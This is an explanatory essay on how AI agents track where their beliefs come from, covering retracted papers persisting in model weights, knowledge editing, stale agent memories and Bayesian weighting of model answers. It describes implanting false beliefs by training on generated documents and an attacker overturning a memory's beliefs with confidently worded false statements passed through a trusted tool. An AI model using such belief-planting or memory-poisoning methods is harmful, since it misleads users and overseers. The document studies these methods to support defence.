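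Training had left some trace of the retractions. All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have agreed on fewer than one. The models also raised only 28 false alarms in about 48,800 answers about the titles and abstracts of other papers. But their explanations were usually wrong. For one sound paper, a model invented a detailed retraction notice from a journal that hadn't published the paper. An agent that saved this notice would add a false record to its memory.

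### Answers with search

A chatbot that can search the web could find the retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. The table counts the papers for which a tool answered all five questions correctly, and the papers it included in its overview or list without a warning.

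| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools designed for research, at the bottom of the table, never got all five answers right. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on databases that miss recent retractions. The scoring was strict, since describing a paper as "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong. The study also tested finished products, so it can't show whether a tool failed to find the notice or found it but didn't use it.

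An experiment by Gracia suggests that finding the notice is harder than using it. He showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The labels made the question easy, and a model doesn't have that help when a search returns a paper without its notice.

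A chatbot that uses few retracted sources isn't necessarily careful. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a 2025 test with one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers.

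These tools are more than a year old, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* that they had asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended one paper as the most directly relevant without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes that benchmarks for AI systems that do science should penalise such citations, using the score:

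R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim)

A system with ten supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, would score 0.9, but a system that repeated the same finding from its weights without a citation would score 1. The measure therefore works only for cited claims, and pretrained claims often have no citation.

### Why the weights can't follow a retraction

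The retraction notice is often missing from the training data. Gracia matched a list of retracted papers against peS2o, a public training corpus of scientific papers, and estimated that the corpus contains about 12,200 of them. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. Later papers also keep repeating the findings. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

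Even if the corpus includes the retraction notice, training processes it like any other document. Suppose a model trains on the cheetah paper, a review that cites it, a magazine article based on the review, and a quiz question about the oldest cheetah. All four make the same answer more probable, and the quiz doesn't name a source. Training on the notice makes its words more probable and may teach the model that the journal withdrew the paper. But it doesn't subtract what the four documents added, because the training program never recorded those amounts separately.

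The weights also contain no list of the beliefs that depended on the paper. If the model had learned from it that cheetahs evolved in Asia, for example, nothing would connect that belief to the retraction notice. Retraining without the paper would not be enough either, because the review, the magazine article and the quiz would still be in the corpus.

### Editing one fact

Researchers have tried to correct models without retraining them by changing only the weights that seem to store a particular fact. *ROME*, a 2022 method, can quite reliably replace a model's answer to one question. For provenance, the effect on beliefs that depend on the changed fact matters more. If an editor changes the Space Needle's date from 1962 to 1961, the model should also move the sixtieth anniversary from 2022 to 2021 but still place the tower in Seattle.

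Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these further changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. It tests whether an edit carries over to logical consequences, to questions that combine the new fact with another, and to other names for the same thing. It also tests whether facts that should stay the same do so. The team counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, accuracy with three editing methods averaged only 38–66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights worked better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on one Llama model. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), accuracy generally fell as questions required more reasoning steps.

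Later methods do better. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called JNO and tests it on 839 edits about popular subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| What the test measures | ROME | Best of nine rivals | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
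| The edited fact itself | 96.3 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| Logical consequences | 53.8 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
| Reasoning that uses the new fact | 37.3 | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| Other names for the subject | 58.2 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 36.1 | 58.7 | 72.4 |

JNO starts with a list of facts that should change along with the edit and another of facts that should stay the same. It plans all the changes together and skips an edit if the plan looks unreliable, which happened for 3.7% of requests. The gains are substantial, but more than a quarter of the logical consequences and more than a quarter of the answers about unrelated facts were still wrong.

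The method also depends on having the list of consequences in advance. A truth maintenance system builds this list as the agent reasons, but JNO has to generate it from logical rules and prompts. An audit found that 95% of the consequences listed in RippleEdits were right, but that figure doesn't measure how many the list missed. Retractions pose a further problem because an edit needs a new value to replace the old one, and a journal that withdraws a paper usually doesn't supply one.

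Training a model on many new documents can spread a change more widely than editing its weights directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim they wanted to teach it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested the model on related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models trained this way usually answered as if the claim were true, while a leading weight-editing method mostly failed to produce this effect.

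Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. This warning is close to a retraction notice, though it didn't say which claim was false. It only slightly lowered the models' agreement with most of the claims. Beliefs also persisted after a warning about their source in the debriefing experiments with suicide notes.

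### An agent that keeps the link but doesn't follow it

An agent whose memories link to their sources doesn't have these problems, but it still has to check the sources. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories inherited from earlier work at a company. According to one, a targeted discount had lost customers and the company must not use it again. That memory linked to a record from day 31. On day 68, a newer record withdrew the prohibition, but the memory didn't change.

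On day 76, the agent could choose two memories to check. For each one, the archive returned the original record and any newer record that replaced it, so one request was enough to reveal the change. On day 79, a competitor cut its prices again, which made the discount tempting, and the agent had to choose among five actions. Nakayashiki counted a decision as stale if the agent still avoided the discount.

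The main run used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models checked the memory in 20% of episodes when its wording included the prohibition, and in 67% when Nakayashiki removed it. Where the newer record existed, 77% of decisions were stale. The figure was 75% in a repeat and also in a second scenario, which involved choosing a supplier.

The models almost always followed the new record once they saw it. All 32 agents that checked the right memory made the decision that fitted the new record, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't check it. When the experimenter used one of the two checks to fetch that record, up-to-date decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten other models, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

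A larger budget helped too, as the next table shows.

| Checks allowed | Chance of a random pick including the stale memory | Agents that checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 88.7% |

With one or two checks, the agents did worse than random choice. Showing them the date of the latest record behind each memory didn't help, but a one-sentence rule to give priority to memories that restrict or forbid one of the possible actions did. In a version with three such memories, the rule raised up-to-date decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. However, it suited that scenario because the outdated prohibition applied to the action that the situation made tempting, and it might not help agents find an outdated sales figure.

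Nakayashiki wrote the change into every scenario, so the results don't show how often memories go stale in practice. In every stale decision, the agent obeyed a prohibition that no longer applied. A memory that permits something the company has since forbidden could do more harm, but the experiments didn't include one.

### What a link makes possible

In both cases, the system carries on as before even though a correction exists. Redirecting one of the two checks repaired nearly all the stale decisions in Nakayashiki's main run, but no number of checks will find the beliefs in a model's weights that rest on a retracted paper.

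An agent with links needn't leave the checking to its model, either. If R is the set of withdrawn records and source(m) is the set of records behind memory m, the memories to review are:

{m : source(m) contains a member of R}

Ordinary software can compute this whenever R changes, as long as source(m) includes the records behind any earlier memories that m was derived from. Doyle's system similarly withdraws unsupported beliefs automatically, and the owner of a fact database can delete the entries. For scientific papers, R largely exists already, because Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, distributes the Retraction Watch database. An agent that stored each paper's identifier could check its memories against the database every night. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) considers a less automatic arrangement where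 the store either names a record for the agent to check or gives a reason that identifies it.

Deleting the affected memories could make matters worse, because the model may know the same finding from pretraining. If the agent erases its note on the cheetah paper, the model may repeat the claim without a warning the next time someone asks about the oldest cheetah. Keeping the note and marking it as retracted would be better, since the larger models in Gracia's experiment nearly always used such a label when it was in the prompt. The agent would still have to retrieve the note before answering, even when the question seems too simple to need memory.

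## Recording the model's answer as a reading from an instrument

An agent can check its notes against a list of retracted papers because each note links to a paper. A date that came from the model's weights has no such link, but the agent can record that at a certain time it asked a named model when a tower was built and received the answer "1962". That record stays true even if the tower was built in 1961, just as a weather log saying that a thermometer read 31°C at noon stays true even if the thermometer was in the sun.

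### Four labels for one date

Suppose the agent stores "The Space Needle dates from 1962", which its model produced with no document in the prompt. The table compares four labels the agent could attach to this claim.

| Label | Is it true? | Checking | Weighing | Withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Observed" | No, the agent saw an answer and not the tower | Gives nothing to open | Suggests too much trust | Names no event that should trigger it |
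| A page that agrees, named as the origin | Usually false or unknown | Works | Hides whether the page and the model are independent | Follows the wrong source |
| "Unsourced" | Yes, as far as the agent's files go | Gives nothing to open | Treats all such beliefs alike | Names no event that should trigger it |
| Elicitation record | Yes | Allows someone to ask the model again | Uses the model's track record | Works by model, version or subject |

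If the agent's software named a page as the origin of the model's answer, the software itself would be creating a post-rationalised citation. Labelling the answer "unsourced" would be accurate, but it would not distinguish the date of a famous tower from a wild guess about an obscure one.

An elicitation record for the date might contain:

- Model and version: GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort
- Training cutoff: April 2026
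- Asked on: 3 November 2026
- Prompt: "What year does the Space Needle date from?", with no document
- Answer: 1962
- Stated confidence: 95%

The cutoff is the model's real one, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The page already marks the model as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Eventually only a successor may be available, so the agent should save the full reply and do any repeats early. The agent can also use the cutoff to identify answers that may be out of date. Who governs a state could have changed by May 2026, but the year the tower opened could not.

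In Doyle's notation, the record gives the belief a proper justification. Let m be "this model answered 1962", t be "tests show that this version is usually right on such questions", and e be "this version is unreliable about towers". The justification for the date n is ({m, t}, {e}, n). Node m is a premise, and t has an ordinary source, the published test results. If the tester corrects those results, the system can find every belief that relied on them.

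This allows more selective withdrawal than making every answer depend on one assumption W, that the weights are right. The owner can withdraw a single version's answers about buildings and keep its answers about chemistry. But the record still doesn't link the date to any training document, so a document's retraction can't trigger the date's withdrawal, and two answers that came from the same bad page won't look connected.

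### Giving the answer a weight

People trust a thermometer because somebody has compared its readings with known temperatures. An agent can weight a model's answer in the same way, by how often the model has been right. Feldman defended his belief about the governor of New York on similar grounds after he had forgotten where he learned it.

Bayes' rule in odds form shows how to use such a record:

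odds after the reading = odds before × P(reading if the claim is true) / P(reading if the claim is false)

Suppose the agent starts at even odds that the date is 1962. Its model answers 1962, which it would do with probability 0.8 if that date were right and 0.2 if it were wrong, so the answer multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 80%. A web page with the same two probabilities also gives 1962. How much the page should change the probability depends on whether the model learned the date from it.

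| How the answer relates to the page | Both give 1962 if it is right | Both give 1962 if it is wrong | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Even chance that the model learned it there | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Model learned it there | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The last row assumes that a model always repeats the date if it learned it from the page. The middle row is closer to the last than to the first because false agreement rarely happens by chance. Copying accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12 in the middle row.

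A page written after GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff of April 2026 can't be where the model learned the date, but the page and the model may both have got it from an older page. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an online essay, describes the same problem among people. David hears from Carol that Alice is a liar and from Bob that she is a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. The agent should count its model and a page as little more than one source unless it has some reason to think they are independent.

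Asking the model ten times doesn't help either. Ten identical answers show that the reading is stable, but a stable reading can still be wrong, like that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Asking a different model is a somewhat better check, though it was probably trained on many of the same pages.

### A memory that does the arithmetic

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that applies Bayes' rule to everything it stores. For each property of a thing, such as the year the Space Needle opened, Nous keeps a set V of candidate values with a probability for each. When it receives an observation of value x with reliability r, it multiplies the probability of x by r and the probability of every other value by

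(1 − r) / (|V| − 1)

where |V| is the number of candidates. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It also saves each change with the probabilities before and after, the time and the supporting text.

With two candidate years and a reliability of 0.8 for both the page and the model, Nous would calculate a 94% probability for the year they agree on. The result would be the same even if the model had learned the year from the page, because the formula treats every observation as independent.

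Singh tested the arithmetic on 385 questions from the LoCoMo conversations, with a language model as grader, and it made no useful difference. The full system scored 69.6%, and a version that simply kept the newest value scored 72.5%. People in these conversations rarely contradict themselves, and Nous had given every statement the same reliability.

Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "maybe" lowered the estimate and "confirmed" raised it. The test had 60 invented scenarios in which facts changed or statements conflicted. Where confident statements tended to be true, Nous always found the current value. The newest-value rule was right 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements was right 90% of the time. Nous got every scenario wrong in one group where Singh reversed the pattern, making the true statements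 hesitant and the false ones confident.

That failure matters for pretrained knowledge because a model can word a guess as confidently as a fact. An attacker can do the same on purpose, and Singh's estimator gave confidently worded false statements an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore added a ceiling that depends on where a statement came from:

r = min(provenance, content)

When the attacker's channel had a ceiling of 0.2, even 50 false statements never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted ones. The ceiling also blocked true corrections, and accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when these arrived through a channel rated 0.3.

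The formula explains both results if there are only two candidate values. An observation with a reliability below 0.5 counts against the value it gives, so a poorly rated page that correctly gives 1962 makes 1962 less probable. Above 0.5, each repetition raises the odds further, without limit. Fifty copies of one page rated 0.55 would produce odds of about 23,000 to 1, and Singh found that the protection failed above a rating of roughly 0.55.

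The protection also failed completely when a trusted tool passed on the attacker's text, because Nous gave the text the tool's rating. Singh concludes that a low rating must follow a statement through every intermediary, but did not build a system that does this. A language model is the same kind of intermediary. It may learn a date from an anonymous forum and later give it to an agent that rates the model highly. The weights contain no record of the forum that the agent could use to lower the rating. Singh's experiments used artificial data and trust ratings fixed in advance, so they show how the formula behaves but not how well it would work in a deployed agent.

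### Whether models know when they know

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of whether models can recall facts and decline to answer when they can't. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate h as:

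h = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. An agent that has just received an answer needs a different figure, the odds that the answer is right. If a is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, those odds are:

a / (h · (1 − a))

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon an a of 58% and an h of 11%, so about 5% of the model's responses were wrong answers. The missing figures for the two Claude models in the table can be calculated from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

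| Model | Right | Wrong | Odds that a given answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 23 to 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 13 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 3.8 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 3.1 to 1 |

Fable answered the most questions correctly, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong. Argon declined or partially answered half the questions, and 4% of its definite answers were wrong. An agent that used Argon would therefore store fewer pretrained beliefs but could trust each of them more.

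An agent that knows nothing else about a question can use these odds as its confidence. It can also use them as the factor in Bayes' rule when there are two candidate answers, equally likely beforehand. With many candidate years, the factor is larger because a wrong model could have given any of several other years, but each year also starts with a lower probability.

The record has to name the model version because these rates change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a later rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model is among the best at recalling facts. The test also changed between those releases, but GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on both versions of the test.

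A model can also state a probability, which would let the agent weigh each answer separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether such numbers match what models do. They gave a model a patient's details and asked how probable a certain condition was. In a separate conversation with the same details, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability p includes everything the model knows about the patient's true state θ, the chosen action A should add nothing to it:

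A ⊥ θ | p

A and θ are independent once p is known. Suppose a model gives each of ten patients a 70% chance of heart disease and diagnoses five of them. If those five consistently turn out to be ill more often than the other five, the model's diagnoses contain information that the 70% leaves out.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations failed, but most of the gaps were small. Knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at high effort, and by 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't make the models pass. Their choices generally shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama on the fever task.

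These models are old by late 2026, and diagnosing a patient from evidence differs from recalling a date. Still, the result gives an agent a reason not to use a stated 95% as the weight of a belief. The agent can store the number as part of the reading, then use answers it has since checked to work out how often this version of the model is right when it states 95%.

### A record from the wrong questions

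A model's record on test questions may not apply to the questions an agent asks, just as a thermometer that is accurate outdoors may be useless in an oven. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and later 2%. On AA-Omniscience, the rate was about 50%. OpenAI's figures and the AA-Omniscience figure come from different questions and measures, and none of them shows how accurate the model is on the dates of towers.

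A test score could understate or overstate a model's reliability on a given question. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so its results probably understate how reliable models are on famous facts such as the Space Needle's date. But an agent needs its model most when it can't find a document, usually because the subject is obscure, and a record built on well-documented questions would overstate the model's reliability there. Leaked test questions seem to be a smaller worry, because the 86 models tested at the launch of the current version scored almost the same on public and private questions.

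The agent's owner can partly solve this by looking up a random sample of the agent's stored answers. If 40 out of 50 are right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. Sampling each subject separately would be better still. The owner can't check answers that no available document covers, so for those the agent has to extrapolate from the sample. It should give them less weight than the sample suggests, since the facts that nobody can look up probably also appeared least often in training.

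### An answer that nobody stands behind

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* raises a different objection. A person who makes a public claim stakes some of their reputation on it. Listeners keep track of how often that person is right on various subjects, ask follow-up questions, and trace the claim back to whoever first witnessed the event. The essay describes a model's text as "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses", with nobody behind it to question or hold responsible.

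An agent can accept all of this and still keep elicitation records, because they present the model's answer as a reading, like a thermometer's, that nobody vouches for, and not as testimony. Testers can also compile the record of reliability by subject that the essay requires, probably more thoroughly for a model than for most people, since they can ask a model 3,000 questions.

Tracing the claim back is harder. A thermometer responds to the air around it, but the model's answer depends on texts about the tower and on the wording of the question. The answer is evidence about the tower only to the extent that those texts were right and training preserved what they said. Asking the model to explain its answer won't establish either condition, because the explanation is another reading from the same instrument. A source report won't establish them either, since it could at best confirm that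 the date came from the weights.

The essay also warns that unsourced claims can pass for consensus. That is a good reason to keep the label attached when an answer leaves the agent. If the user pastes "1962" into a guidebook without the label, readers will take the date as the writer's own testimony. A later model may train on the guidebook, and an agent may then count the guidebook and that model as two sources.

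### Knowledge used in reading

The hardest objection concerns knowledge the agent uses without asking for it. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that every observation depends on other knowledge. For a report such as "this tie is green" to express knowledge, it has to be a reliable sign that the tie is green, and the speaker has to know that it is reliable. In Sellars's example, a shop assistant named John sells ties under newly installed electric lights and calls a blue tie green until a customer takes him outside to look at it. To report colours by sight, John has to know which kinds of light show them properly.

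An agent that reads "the Needle opened in 1962" on a web page is in John's position. It needs to know which tower people call the Needle, and that "opened" means the tower began admitting visitors, not that construction began. Nous depends on the same kind of knowledge, because a language model turns each sentence into a thing, a property and a value before Nous does any arithmetic. On 30 facts about a software project, this step cut the share of questions that Nous could answer from 100% to 97%. The label on such a belief identifies the sentence but doesn't record the pretrained knowledge that the model used to interpret it.

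The agent could also treat reading a page as an elicitation. The record would then contain the model's version, the page in the prompt, the question "When did the tower open?" and the answer. If that version later proves bad at telling opening dates from construction dates, the owner can find every date it extracted and have another model reread the saved pages. The record still wouldn't include all the background knowledge behind each answer.

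Sellars didn't think that knowledge needs such a list. He held that inquiry is rational because it can correct itself and question any claim, "though not all at once". An agent can likewise question a single piece of background knowledge when it has reason to doubt it. For example, it can ask the model which tower "the Needle" refers to and store the answer with its own elicitation record.

But John had daylight and a neighbour to check against, whereas an agent that asks the same model may get the same mistake back, because the weights that produced the misreading also produce the reply. To find out that the page was about a different Needle, the agent would need a source outside those weights, such as a map, a person who knows the city, or a model with different training data.
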